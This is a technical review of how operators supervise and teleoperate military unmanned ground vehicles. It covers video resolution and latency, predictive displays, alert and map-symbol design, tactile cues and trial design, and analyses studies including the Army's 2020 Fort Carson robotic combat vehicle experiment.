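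Two cameras side by side can restore some depth perception. In a 1998 study, drivers with stereo video hit fewer obstacles than drivers with ordinary video, but stereo also tended to increase motion sickness and stress. A 2003 study of shipboard cranes found no benefit from stereo, and a 1991 study found a benefit only for inexperienced people doing difficult tasks. Stereo is probably better suited to briefly taking over the driving among rocks and ditches than to watching video for hours.

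A wider field of view helps with turning and with unfamiliar ground. It also fits more of the scene onto the same screen, which shrinks objects and makes the vehicle seem faster, so drivers slow down. Zheng and colleagues' camera covered 55 by 33 degrees on a display of 1,420 by 800 pixels, or about 0.7 milliradians per pixel. At 20 meters, the 30-centimeter rock from the earlier obstacle example would be about 21 pixels tall, and the 60-centimeter ditch only about three. A wider lens that spread the same pixels over twice the angle in each direction would shrink the ditch to one or two pixels, and the operator would probably drive into it.

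In 2001, researchers suggested showing the scene at its natural scale and letting the driver change the field of view electronically. The driver of a scout vehicle could use the natural view between obstacles and a wide one for a tight turn.

A 2004 study found that a camera that turns independently of the vehicle helps with searching. The operator also needs one to look for people before restarting the vehicle. But if she forgets that the camera is pointing left, she may steer as if it were pointing ahead. A fixed forward camera for driving and a separate movable one for looking around would avoid this, but would require a second video stream.

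### Sharing the radio link between detail and smoothness

Before compression, the data that a video stream needs is:

data rate = frames per second × pixels per frame × bits per pixel

A black-and-white picture of 640 by 480 pixels with 8 bits per pixel, sent 10 times a second, needs about 25 megabits per second. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction quadruples the data in each frame, so the same link can carry only 2.5 frames per second. Compression greatly reduces the data rate, but the designer still has to choose between a sharper picture and a smoother one.

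The studies collected by Chen and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 8 to 10 frames per second for driving. In a 1991 study, drivers of remote ground vehicles did no worse when the rate fell from 30 frames per second to 7.5. A 1994 study found that performance suffered at 5 or 6 frames per second and that remote tasks became almost impossible below 3. In a 2003 study, drivers took longer and reported more workload at 2 or 4 frames per second, and the researchers recommended at least 8. The drivers' errors in navigation, target identification and situation awareness did not differ significantly between 2 and 16 frames per second, so a low rate may be tolerable when nobody is steering.

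Above 10 frames per second, extra capacity is probably better used for higher resolution than for more frames, unless the vehicle is moving fast. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 5 meters between frames at two frames per second and 1.25 meters at eight.

### Driving behind a delay

The operator sees video after a delay. At 10 m/s, a half-second delay means the vehicle has moved 5 meters since the camera captured the image, so a rock that appears 25 meters ahead is only 20 meters away.

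If the operator takes one second to react and her command takes another 0.1 seconds to arrive, the vehicle covers 11 more meters before it brakes. Braking at 3 m/s² takes almost 17 meters, and only 9 remain, so the vehicle hits the rock. At 5 m/s, with the same delays, it stops about 13 meters short of the rock.

Germany's regulation on remotely driven road vehicles, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), defines a similar distance, which is how far a vehicle travels without the remote driver's control because of transmission delay. It also requires drivers to learn what causes delay and how to compensate for it. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a note by the law firm CMS, says the rules took effect on December 1, 2025, for a five-year trial. *Teleoperation Takes the Wheel*,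 by Soliton Systems, a company that sells video links, gives the limit for video delay as 200 milliseconds, during which a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 2 meters.

On real links, the round trip for a command and the returning picture usually takes between 0.1 seconds and more than one second, according to Zheng and colleagues, who also cite a satellite link between Washington and California that took about 0.75 seconds. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports delays of about 0.1 seconds to the vehicle and 0.3 seconds back over a wireless network.

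The table gives older measurements from the 2006 review.

| Date | Task | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Simulated driving | 170 ms | Significantly worse vehicle control |
| 1993 | Pointing at targets | 225 ms instead of 8.3 ms | Movements took 64% longer, and error rates more than tripled |
| 1966 | Remote manipulation | 300 ms | People stopped connecting their commands to the machine's response |
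| 2002 | Inserting and extracting an object | More than 500 ms | The task took significantly longer |
| 2002 | Remote control in general | More than about 1 s | Operators began to move, wait for the result and move again |

These figures don't set a single limit for safe delay, because the effect of a delay depends on the vehicle's speed. The 1988 drivers were holding a lane at 55 miles per hour, so their vehicle moved about 4 meters during a 170-millisecond delay. A supply robot at walking pace would move only about a quarter of a meter.

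Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, found an even sharper limit in 180 simulated drives at a target speed of 30 kilometers per hour. The car completed every route with 150 milliseconds of one-way video delay but fewer than half with 225. Adding a delay to the steering commands made it fail sooner.

The driver in these runs was lane-keeping software that steered as if each picture were current, so its corrections came late and the car swung from side to side. People can learn to anticipate the delay. In a 2020 study by Zheng and colleagues, 19 people drove a simulated truck around an 810-meter course at about 30 miles per hour with a round-trip delay of 0.9 seconds. They finished in about 63 seconds on average, compared with 60 without the delay, but their average distance from the centerline roughly doubled, from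 0.8 meters to 1.7, which could mean a collision on a track between trees.

The test probably understates the problem for an ordinary operator. It left out two people who still struggled after an hour of training, and the simulation included no data loss. But it excluded runs that averaged under 25 miles per hour, so drivers couldn't slow down much to compensate, as a real operator usually could.

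Varying delay may be harder to handle than a longer but steady delay, because the operator can't learn how early to steer. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites research in which varying delay on a mobile network degraded remote driving. Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between steady and varying delay, but the varying delay they tested changed by less than a tenth of its average. The control unit can hold back early frames so that every frame appears equally late. This makes steering more predictable, but the picture lags farther behind the vehicle.

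### Slowing down, predicting or letting the vehicle steer

Driving more slowly is the most dependable remedy because it needs no new software and reduces the effect of every kind of delay. With a half-second video delay, the operator has to stay below 4 m/s to keep the vehicle within 2 meters of where the video shows it. Lower speed makes the mission longer and perhaps leaves the vehicle in view of an enemy for more time.

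A predictive display estimates where the vehicle is now and shows the operator that position. It can draw a ghost vehicle on the old picture, or shift the whole picture to the view from the estimated position. Zheng and colleagues used the second method. Their software estimated the vehicle's position, speed and heading with this rule:

estimated rate of change = last reported rate + gain × (last reported value − earlier estimate for that moment)

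If the software finds that it had placed the vehicle too far left half a second ago, it moves its present estimate to the right. A higher gain corrects errors faster but can make the estimate overshoot, and longer delays require a lower gain. The software averaged this estimate of heading with one calculated from the driver's steering commands, which it received without delay.

With this display, the average distance from the centerline fell from 1.7 meters to about 1.2, recovering roughly half of the accuracy lost to the delay. Drivers also moved the steering wheel less. In a 2004 study in the Army review, people using a different predictive display finished 17 percent faster and had a fifth as many collisions. That display also added a view from behind the robot and three-dimensional distance information, so prediction may explain only part of the gain.

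A simulator can redraw the view from any position, but a real camera can't take a picture from a position it hasn't reached, so software has to stretch the old picture and fill the gaps. Brudnak, in *Predictive Displays for High Latency Teleoperation*, added this gap filling and compared the display with delayed and undelayed driving in two 12-person experiments. The abstract of an earlier paper by Brudnak reports significant improvement over uncorrected delay. The display can't show a soldier who stepped onto the track after the camera took the picture, and the vehicle's predicted position will be wrong if its wheels are slipping in mud.

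The operator can also choose the path and leave the steering to the vehicle. *Operator interface design issues in a low-bandwidth and high-latency vehicle teleoperation system* describes a method for links that can't carry live video. The vehicle sends a still image, the operator marks a path on it, and the vehicle follows the path. Because the vehicle corrects its own steering, a two-second delay postpones the operator's next instruction but doesn't make the vehicle weave.

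This works only if the vehicle can follow the path accurately and stop for anything new. On uneven ground, the software may also misjudge the distance to a marked point. A person still has to spot the ditches and deep puddles that the sensors miss, and may have only one old picture to work from.

### Sound and tilt at Fort Carson

The soldiers who tried the Army's experimental robotic combat vehicles in the summer of 2020 asked for some simple additions. According to Breaking Defense, Sergeant Matthew Morris, who drove one, said he had no audio because nobody had thought to fit a microphone. Major Corey Wallace added that a vehicle on guard has to pick up the sound of branches breaking around it. According to AFCEA, the crew also needs to hear any noise from the vehicle that could give it away to an enemy.

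Sound would also help the operator drive. An engine that races while the picture stands still suggests that the wheels are slipping, and a scrape may reveal an obstacle outside the camera's view. Audio needs far less data than video. It also makes the radio harder to hear, so the operator should be able to turn it down while the vehicle drives itself.

Wallace also suggested an artificial horizon, a display of the vehicle's tilt like the one in an aircraft cockpit, to warn operators when the vehicle is about to tip. In an earlier study, from 2004, operators whose display showed the robot's tilt relative to gravity chose flatter and more direct routes and finished sooner. Chen and colleagues caution that the benefit may be limited to confusing surroundings and stressful work.

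The warning has to come well before the tipping point. On firm, even ground, a stationary vehicle tips sideways when:

tan(tilt) = half the distance between its left and right wheels / height of its center of gravity

A vehicle with wheels 2 meters apart and a center of gravity 1.25 meters high will tip over on a side slope of about 39 degrees. If it is turning uphill at 5 m/s on a 15-meter radius, the limit falls to about 29 degrees, and a bump could tip it on an even gentler slope.

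A tilt sensor measures only the ground the vehicle is already on. AFCEA reports that Morris wanted to look downward as the vehicle approached a slope. This would let the driver stop before driving onto it. A camera angled down over the front edge could provide this view, and the tilt display would then warn the driver if she had misjudged the slope.

Neither press account reports a test of any of these additions. Brigadier General Ross Coffman said that soldiers needed about 30 minutes to learn to operate the robots. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but it allows very little practice at judging a side slope through a camera.

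### When a supervisor needs video

While the vehicle drives itself, continuous video can hinder the operator more than it helps her. A 2000 study found that people who viewed a scene from within, as ground robots show it, tended to fixate on what was in front of them more than people who viewed it from outside. If an operator who is also a gunner fixates on the video in this way, she may miss an enemy near her own vehicle. Robotics experts at Carnegie Mellon, interviewed for a 2004 study, thought video and maps were both useful but saw no need to show them at the same time.

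For ordinary supervision, the vehicle could send a still picture when the operator requests one, and automatically when it stops or slows unexpectedly. Sending one picture every 30 seconds takes about 1/300 of the data needed for video of the same resolution at 10 frames per second, before compression. But a vehicle on the wrong path may not stop or signal for help, and at 6 m/s it travels 180 meters in 30 seconds. Sending a picture every 50 meters would give the operator more chances to notice the error, and she could choose shorter intervals near people or water.

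Continuous video is more useful when the operator is looking for something the software may have missed. Team MARBLE's supervisor did this underground with one picture per second, well below the rate needed for steering. Full-rate video makes sense when the operator expects to take over within seconds, for example at a stream crossing.

Switching from stills to teleoperation creates a danger, because the operator can mistake the last still for live video of a stationary vehicle. The operator control unit should show the age of each picture and keep the joystick inactive until live frames are arriving steadily.

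## Showing the vehicle's health, location and requests for help

While the vehicle drives itself, the operator follows it mainly on a map, with a few indicators of its condition. She may have only a second or two to look at them between target alerts and radio calls. A good display lets her see in that time that the vehicle has stopped or is running low on power. Otherwise, she may not find out until her commander asks why it hasn't arrived.

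### What to show and when to interrupt

The table lists what the operator should be able to tell at a glance and gives a reasonable rule for when each item should trigger an alert.

| Item | How to show it | When to alert the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Map symbol with the age of the last report | The position is too old to act on, or the vehicle has left its approved area |
| Moving or stopped | A mark on the symbol | The vehicle stops where no halt was planned |
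| Driving mode | A word beside the symbol, such as "autonomous" or "emergency stop" | The mode changes without her command |
| Intended path | A line ahead of the symbol | The new path leaves the corridor she approved |
| Link quality | Signal bars | The link has failed or is about to |
| Fuel or battery | Distance the vehicle can still travel | It has just enough left to return |
| Faults | The failed part and what the vehicle can no longer do | The fault affects brakes, steering or obstacle detection |
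| Need for help | A mark that stays until she answers | Always |

The display should alert the operator to a problem only if she has to act on it and waiting would make things worse. Anything else can stay on the screen until she looks. A failed brake needs an alert, for example, while a failed spare camera can wait until the next halt. Requests for help also differ in urgency. If a vehicle has stopped under cover, its request could start as a silent mark on the map, with a sound added if nobody answers within a minute. If it is blocking a road, the sound should come at once.

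Fixed alert thresholds work badly for fuel and battery charge because the amount needed to return depends on the vehicle's distance from base. Suppose the vehicle uses 4 percent of its charge per kilometer and the unit wants a reserve of 10 percent. Four kilometers from base, the vehicle needs 16 percent to get back, so the alert should come at 26 percent. One kilometer from base, the alert can wait until 14 percent. An alert fixed at 20 percent would be too late at four kilometers and needlessly early at one.

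One failure can set off several alerts. If the generator fails, the voltage drops, a camera switches off, and then the radio does too. The operator control unit should group these into a single alert that starts with the earliest fault. Otherwise the operator has to dismiss three messages before she can work out what happened.

### Old positions and misleading green lights

When the radio link drops, the symbol on the map stays at the last reported position and looks just like a vehicle that has stopped. If the vehicle was moving at 6 m/s and its last report is 20 seconds old, it could be 120 meters away. The control unit can show this by drawing a circle around the symbol:

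radius = position error + top speed × age of the last report

With a position error of 5 meters and a top speed of 6 m/s, the circle's radius is 125 meters after 20 seconds and 725 meters after two minutes. By then the circle is too large to help find the vehicle, but it still warns the operator not to use the symbol's position for artillery coordinates or send a recovery crew there.

Between position reports, a gray symbol labeled "last report 40 s ago" is safer than a symbol that the software keeps moving along the planned route. The moving symbol would make the map look smoother, but a vehicle stuck behind a fallen tree would appear to drive on. The label has to count from when the vehicle measured its position, because a message delayed in a queue can contain an old position even if it arrived a second ago.

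A green health light can mislead an operator if it shows only that the radio link works. Suppose the vehicle's radio sends a message every second, and the control unit shows a green light whenever one arrives. The radio may keep sending after the driving computer has frozen or the brakes have lost pressure, but an operator who sees green beside the vehicle's name will probably assume that the whole vehicle is working.

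That light should be labeled "link". A separate light for the vehicle's health should turn green only if the driving software, brakes and sensors have each passed a recent check. If a result is missing, the light should turn gray for "unknown". The checks have to test whether each part is doing its job. For example, the driving software could send a number that goes up each time it finishes planning a stretch of path. If messages keep arriving but the number stays the same, the software has frozen. A camera covered in mud still sends pictures on time, so its check has to examine the images themselves.

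The operator needs the line showing a vehicle's intended path to notice that the vehicle is on the wrong road. Even a well-designed health light won't indicate this if the vehicle is working properly.

### How large the map symbols should be

A large symbol is easier to see and press on a touch screen, but it hides more of the map. In *The Effects of Symbol Size and Workload Level on Status Awareness*, a Virginia Tech thesis sponsored by the Army Research Laboratory, Lockett (2006) tested how symbol size affects the time people take to notice that a vehicle has stopped.

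In one experiment, twelve civilians aged 20 to 35 sat 20 inches from an 18-inch touch screen. Four round symbols marked R, for "robotic", moved across a map at one pixel per second. After 3 to 18 seconds, one stopped. Each participant held down the space bar, released it on noticing the stop and then touched the stopped symbol. In some trials, the map also showed 8 or 12 distracting symbols of the same size, marked A for armored vehicles.

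The symbols came in three sizes, which the thesis expresses as visual angles because a symbol looks smaller from farther away. An arc minute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the conversion is:

symbol height = arc minutes × viewing distance / 3,438

| | 20 arc minutes | 40 arc minutes | 69 arc minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height at 20 inches | 0.116 in (3 mm) | 0.233 in (6 mm) | 0.400 in (10 mm) |
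| Time to notice the stop | Significantly longer than for both larger sizes | No significant difference from 69 | No significant difference from 40 |
| Time to touch the symbol afterwards | About three times as long as at 40 | No significant difference from 69 | No significant difference from 40 |
| Extra touches needed | Five to eight times as many as at 40 | No significant difference from 69 | No significant difference from 40 |

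The thesis shows the average times to notice a stop only on a chart, which runs to nine seconds. The number of distracting symbols had no significant overall effect on these times, though the result was close to significant, and people were significantly slower with 12 distracting symbols than with none. Both the number of distracting symbols and symbol size affected participants' ratings of their workload, and participants said that size mattered more to them.

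Lockett concludes that a symbol of 40 arc minutes may be large enough for a bare-handed operator in a stationary vehicle under low to moderate workload. This is 0.35 inches high at a viewing distance of 30 inches. The experiment did not test gloves or a vehicle bouncing across country, and both would probably require larger symbols. Participants only had to wait for a stop, so a busy operator is likely to take longer to respond.

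Some participants also said the largest symbols were so big that it was hard to tell whether they were moving. This makes sense given the screen's resolution, because at one pixel per second the smallest symbol took about 11 seconds to move by its own width, the middle one 21 seconds and the largest 36.

The display would be better if the vehicle's symbol changed when the vehicle stopped, for example to a square. The operator would not have to judge movement, and could look up a minute later and still see that the vehicle had stopped. The experiment used plain symbols because military standards discouraged designers from using color, shape or flashing to show a change in status. Lockett suggests that the control unit could use its own, clearer symbols and convert them to the standard ones when it sends the vehicle's position to other units.

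### Why people miss changes on a busy screen

A sudden change on a screen normally produces a flicker that draws the eye. If something else flashes at the same moment, or if the operator is looking at another window, she misses the flicker and can find the change only by comparing the screen with her memory of it. Few people remember a crowded map well enough to do this. In a 2004 experiment by Durlach, people noticed 79 percent of changes in icon positions on a military map, but only 37 percent when a window closed at the same time.

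The change blindness described at the start was found in the first of two experiments in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009). In that experiment, 16 participants supervised an aircraft and a ground vehicle. During each five-minute mission, they had to watch the map for icons that jumped, identify targets seen from the aircraft, answer radio calls and help the ground vehicle at seven stops.

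Participants noticed 35 percent of the jumps that happened while they were working with the aircraft, but only 13 percent of those while the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. Raising the workload from 10 aircraft targets to 20 reduced the share of jumps they noticed during the aircraft task from 42 to 28 percent.

The flashing bar got people to respond to the vehicle within a few seconds, but it also made them miss changes elsewhere on the map. They would miss fewer if the bar flashed once and then stayed lit. The map could also mark each change, for example with an arrow from the icon's old position to its new one, until the operator touches it. The operator could then deal with the stopped vehicle first and still learn that an enemy unit had moved. The study tested neither remedy.

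### Giving help to an operator who is missing changes

In the second experiment, another 16 people did the same job, always with 20 aircraft targets. The three conditions differed in who had software to identify the targets for them in the second half of a mission. In one condition, everyone received this aid at the halfway point. In the adaptive condition, the simulation switched it on only for people who had noticed fewer than two of the four icon jumps so far. In the third condition, nobody received it.

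| | No aid | Aid for everyone | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps noticed in the second half | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People did significantly better on all three measures with either kind of aid than with no aid. They noticed significantly more jumps and reported less workload with the adaptive aid than when everyone received the aid, but their answers about the situation did not differ significantly.

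Parasuraman and colleagues take this as evidence for adapting automation to the individual, but that conclusion is doubtful because nearly everyone performed badly enough to trigger the aid. The simulation withheld it in only four of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition. In the other 60, people got the same help at the same moment as in the condition where everyone received it. The results also stayed the same when the researchers left out the people who hadn't triggered the aid. Something other than adaptation must therefore explain most of the gap between the two conditions, though the cause isn't clear from the article.

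The researchers also point out that 13 people who had noticed few jumps caught up with the three who had done well enough to go without aid. But each half of a mission had only four jumps, so some of the three had probably been lucky in the first half, and some of the 13 unlucky. The gap would have narrowed somewhat even without the aid.

The experiment provides good evidence that an overloaded operator watches the map better when software takes over one of her other tasks, but little evidence about when the software should take over. A unit could simply switch the aid on before the busiest part of a mission.

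Adaptive aid would also be harder to arrange in the field. The simulation tracked when each icon jumped and required people to press a key. On a real mission, the control unit could time how long the operator takes to acknowledge a stop or a fault, and offer help if she takes much longer than usual. It would have to show clearly when the aid is on, as the simulation did with a spoken and written message. Otherwise she may keep identifying targets that the software is already handling, or leave them to software that has switched off.

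### Calling the operator by touch or sound

A vibration or a sound can alert an operator who is looking at another screen. *The Effect of Audio and Tactile Cues on Soldier Decision Making* (Savick, Elliott and colleagues, 2008) tested both with ten soldiers from Fort Knox. Each soldier fought as a tank gunner in a war game on one screen while three simulated robots moved along routes on another. At each waypoint, a robot asked for directions, and the soldier had to turn to the second screen, select the robot and choose the compass direction to its next waypoint.

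In the visual condition, a voice in the soldier's headphones announced that a robot needed help, and the soldier used the map to work out which way the robot should go. In the sound condition, software made the voice seem to come from that direction. In the touch condition, one of eight units on a belt vibrated to show the direction, with north at the front of the body. The map was available in all three conditions.

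| | Visual | Three-dimensional sound | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 6.5 s | 6.6 s | 5.5 s |
| Correct directions | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Rating of mental demand | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |

Soldiers responded significantly faster, by about a second, with touch than with sound or in the visual condition. Accuracy did not differ significantly. They rated mental demand significantly lower with touch than with sound, but not significantly lower than in the visual condition.

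The belt's vibration both signaled a request for help and indicated which way the vehicle should go, while soldiers in the visual condition had to read the direction from the map. The results therefore don't show that vibration is a better way to call for help. A fair test would have compared a vibration that gave no direction with the plain spoken message. Also, a real vehicle that could work out which way to go wouldn't need help choosing. The belt could more usefully show information the vehicle does have, such as which side an obstacle is on.

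Directional sound gave the soldiers the same information as the belt, but it didn't make them faster. Savick and colleagues suggest this was because the software used one general model of hearing for everybody, although people's ears differ. Listeners also often confuse sounds in front of them with sounds behind them. Spoken words such as "two o'clock" would avoid both problems.

A newer study, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), tested touch as a warning about hazards near the vehicle. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in Britain monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone. About ten seconds into each trial, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles approached. Participants tracked them through four camera views, a vest with 40 vibrating units, or both. In the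 touch-only condition, the screens were off.

After each trial, participants rated their own situation awareness. For the ground vehicle, the average score was 21.3 with the screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. For the drone, it was 16.0 with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. Across both vehicles, scores were significantly higher with the vest, alone or combined with the screens, than with the screens alone. Workload ratings did not differ significantly among the three displays.

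The high scores with blank screens should make readers cautious. A person with only the vest knew nothing about the road, the weather or any object that the vest didn't signal. The score adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation was, so someone with less to look at can score higher without knowing more. Participants also told the experimenter how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often they were right.

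The trials also left out waiting, the hardest part of supervision. In every trial, a hazard arrived after a warning tone, and the vest signaled the approaching vehicles correctly. An operator may respond differently after two hours without a signal from the vest, or after several false warnings.

In pilot tests, vibrations that swept across the body worked for a single hazard but confused people when there were several. Short pulses at one spot were easier to tell apart. Distinct signals matter even more if the operator already wears a belt that signals targets. The vehicle's requests for help would then need a clearly different pattern, or she might not know whether a buzz meant an enemy behind her or a robot stuck at a tree.

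### Showing why the vehicle does what it does

Soldiers who rode in self-driving vehicles wanted to know what the software was about to do, and a supervisor may also want to know why. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave each of 45 college students one of three displays for a simulated ground robot that accompanied a squad.

The first display had four icons, each green, yellow or red, for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Separate icons are sensible because the operator can see a mechanical fault even when the radio link is good. The second display also colored zones of the map where conditions helped or harmed the robot, such as rough ground or radio jamming. The third added the robot's predicted condition at the end of its route and faded the zones that were uncertain.

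| Average | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on which icons were green | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Correct on why an icon had changed | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust score, before and after | 55, 53 | 57, 61 | 61, 60 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38 | 37 | 41 |

Students who saw the zones were far better at explaining why an icon had changed. But the first display didn't contain that information, so the result mainly shows that people can read a reason when it is on the screen. On questions that all three groups could answer from their displays, no two groups differed significantly. Students who saw the predictions in the third display also didn't do significantly better than those who used the second.

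Of the three groups, only the students who saw reasons without predictions came to trust the robot more, and this pattern didn't show up in a second questionnaire. More trust is useful only if the robot is reliable, and the experiment didn't test whether students could tell when the robot was wrong.

The extra information did not significantly increase workload. But the students only had to watch the display, so the study can't show how much attention a gunner would have to give it. Scores on which icons were green were slightly lower with the added zones, which may have distracted the students, though the difference could also be due to chance.

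*Soldier–Robot Team Communication* (2018), by Barber, Abich and colleagues, comes closer to a soldier's real job. It examines a robot's status reports and questions, not its reasoning. Soldiers looked for threats in a simulated town while a robot used a small display to ask them for help with routes and buildings. According to the abstract, the longer soldiers took to respond to a visual report, the higher they rated their workload and the less they liked the display. This doesn't establish the cause. A confusing report may slow a soldier down, but a soldier who is already overloaded will also be slow.

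Soldiers expected status updates more or less often depending on how hard their main task was, and 75 percent quickly settled on either pictures or text for the robot's reports. A control unit should therefore let soldiers choose the format and frequency of routine reports. The researchers avoided highlighting routes and buildings in red, yellow or green, because people already associate those colors with stopping, caution and going. Avoiding these colors would also keep soldiers from mistaking a highlighted building for a fault.

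Reading a vehicle's explanations can take much of an operator's time. If the vehicle makes a decision every 20 seconds and each explanation takes three seconds to read, an operator who reads them all spends 15 percent of her time on one vehicle and 60 percent on four. A line showing the intended path is much quicker to check, so the map can always show it. The explanations can appear when she touches the vehicle's symbol, when the vehicle changes its route or when it requests help.

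A short reason is most useful with a request for help. "Stopped: water ahead, depth unknown" lets the operator start looking for a way around at once, while "Help needed" leaves her to find the cause first. But the reason can be wrong. If the vehicle's software has mistaken tall grass for a wall, the message will report a wall, so the request should include a current picture for the operator to check before she plans a detour.

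## Testing whether supervision works

A crew may be unable to manage a vehicle even if the army has chosen its alert threshold, stopping rules and displays carefully. A trial can reveal this beforehand if the crew faces the same tasks, terrain and problems as in the field, and if the records are detailed enough to show what happened when several problems occurred at once.

### Setting up the trial

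The designers should decide on the tasks and the crew first. If the operator will also fire a gun and answer the radio in the field, she has to do both in the trial, with no more people in the control vehicle than the unit will have.

Tests also need a baseline. In *Study Design to Assess the Autonomous Mobility of the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle*, a draft plan for the XUV trials, Bodt and Brodeen proposed that two teams of soldiers first drive manned Humvees around both test courses, for 16 laps in total, to measure how fast people could cross the same ground. They acknowledge as a weakness that the manned and robotic runs would fall on different days, when the ground might be wetter or drier. Runs without an operator are another useful comparison because, as *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) points out, operators can introduce errors and interruptions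 of their own.

Training should continue until each soldier meets a standard, such as five restarts in a row without skipping the check for people, because a fixed number of hours leaves some soldiers unready. Alban and colleagues had soldiers practice on a simulator that reproduced the Fort Bliss test range. This is efficient, but it also teaches soldiers the terrain, so a trial should include ground they have never seen.

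Terrain, speed and distance should vary independently so that analysts can separate their effects. Bodt and Brodeen's main experiment combined three distances (500, 1,000 and 2,000 meters), two speeds, two courses, two teams, and runs with and without a line of sight to the vehicle. Repeating each combination three times gives 144 missions, scheduled over six days. Before each mission, the team would shift the starting point sideways and choose the direction at random to keep the vehicle from repeating its last path. The plan left the tenth day free to make up lost runs.

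Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, compared the number and type of interventions in arid and wooded terrain, and how long operators took to gain situation awareness in each. The abstract gives no figures. The time measure is worth copying because a long delay before the operator understands the situation suggests a problem with the display, whereas many interventions suggest a problem with the driving software.

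Planting targets is harder to get right. If real targets are as rare as in the field, measuring the hit rate may take weeks. It is better to test the detector separately, on hundreds of objects, and give the crew a realistic mix of many tractors and warm rocks and very few tanks. Some missions should contain no targets, and the crew shouldn't know which ones.

The designers should also script failures. A test plan by VTTI (2024), Virginia Tech's transportation institute, covers a vehicle that follows another along a highway. It includes commanded holds at 5 and 15 miles per hour, three emergency stops triggered from a tablet, and one vehicle intruding on the road. Testers record stopping distances and errors. These tests show whether the machine stops. To test supervision, the failures have to surprise the operator, half of them in quiet minutes and half while she is checking a target alert.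 The difference in her response times between the two conditions shows how much checking alerts slows her down. The low traffic cones at Fort Bliss worked well as a scripted failure because nobody had to tamper with the software, but testers should move such obstacles between runs.

The operator control unit should log every stop and takeover automatically, while an observer notes what the software can't detect, such as the operator looking away from the screen. Interviews should come last, on the same day. Each crew member should answer alone before the crew talks as a group, so that one person's opinion doesn't influence the others' answers.

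### What to record for each event

For each event, the log should include the time, the cause, who or what noticed it first, how long the operator took to respond, how long it took to resume driving or decide on an alert, and what else the crew missed meanwhile. Analysts usually have to add the missed events afterwards by comparing the log with the script, since the crew can't report what they didn't notice.

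The table gives an invented example of one operator supervising one vehicle from 10:00 to 10:30. Both delays are measured from the start of the event.

| Time | Event and cause | Noticed first by | Operator responded | Resumed or decided | Missed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | False alarm: warm rock | Software | 5 s | 25 s | Nothing |
| 10:06:00 | Vehicle halted: fallen tree | Vehicle | 10 s | 130 s | Nothing |
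| 10:13:00 | False alarm: tractor | Software | 5 s | 25 s | Nothing |
| 10:17:00 | Emergency stop: ditch ahead | Safety crew | 10 s | 220 s | One radio call |
| 10:18:00 | Correct alert: planted tank | Software | 170 s | 190 s | Nothing |
| 10:21:15 | False alarm: shed | Software | 5 s | 25 s | Nothing |
| 10:27:00 | Miss: planted tank, no alert | Nobody | Never | Never | The tank |

The vehicle stopped twice in half an hour and there were three false alarms, which is 4 stops and 6 false alarms per hour. The time the operator was occupied by each event is its total time minus her response delay. This adds up to 20 + 120 + 20 + 210 + 20 + 20 = 410 seconds out of 1,800, or 23 percent. The true share is higher because the log leaves out routine radio calls and glances at the map.

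Half an hour is too short to estimate rates reliably. If false alarms come at random, three in that time are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 18 per hour, with 95 percent confidence.

Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, use secondary tasks to measure how well a robot tolerates neglect and how efficient its interface is. An operator in a realistic trial already has to answer radio calls, so her missed and late replies can provide this measurement without an artificial task.

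### Gunnery and trust at Fort Carson

The Army's 2020 experiment at Fort Carson produced crew scores as well as opinions. *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* (Roque) reports that it used four robots and two control vehicles based on the Bradley. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that 12 soldiers from one platoon took part. Four operated the control vehicles, and eight served as operators and gunners for the robots.

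The soldiers trained in simulation and then on the vehicles. During live fire, experienced evaluators recorded each robot crew and scored its engagements on how quickly it dealt with the targets. A crew needed at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement.

| Crew | Scores in seven engagements | Total | Engagements qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100, 89, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 689 | 7 |
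| 4 | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 600 | 6 |
| 6 | 100, 85, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 685 | 7 |
| 7 | 0, 5, 94, 0, 100, 100, 0 | 299 | 3 |

The article gives crew 3's total as 684, but the crew's scores add up to 689, which also fits the printed average for all crews. The article mentions ten engagements but lists scores for only seven.

Crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failures because it identified and engaged targets too slowly.

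Trust was much lower than one might expect from the scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, operators rated the robot's trustworthiness at 1.57 on average and gunners rated it at 3.50. They rated its autonomous capability at 1.43 and 2.00, respectively. Robot operators rated their trust in the cameras and other systems for seeing their surroundings at 26 out of 100, compared with 43 to 52 among soldiers in the other three positions.

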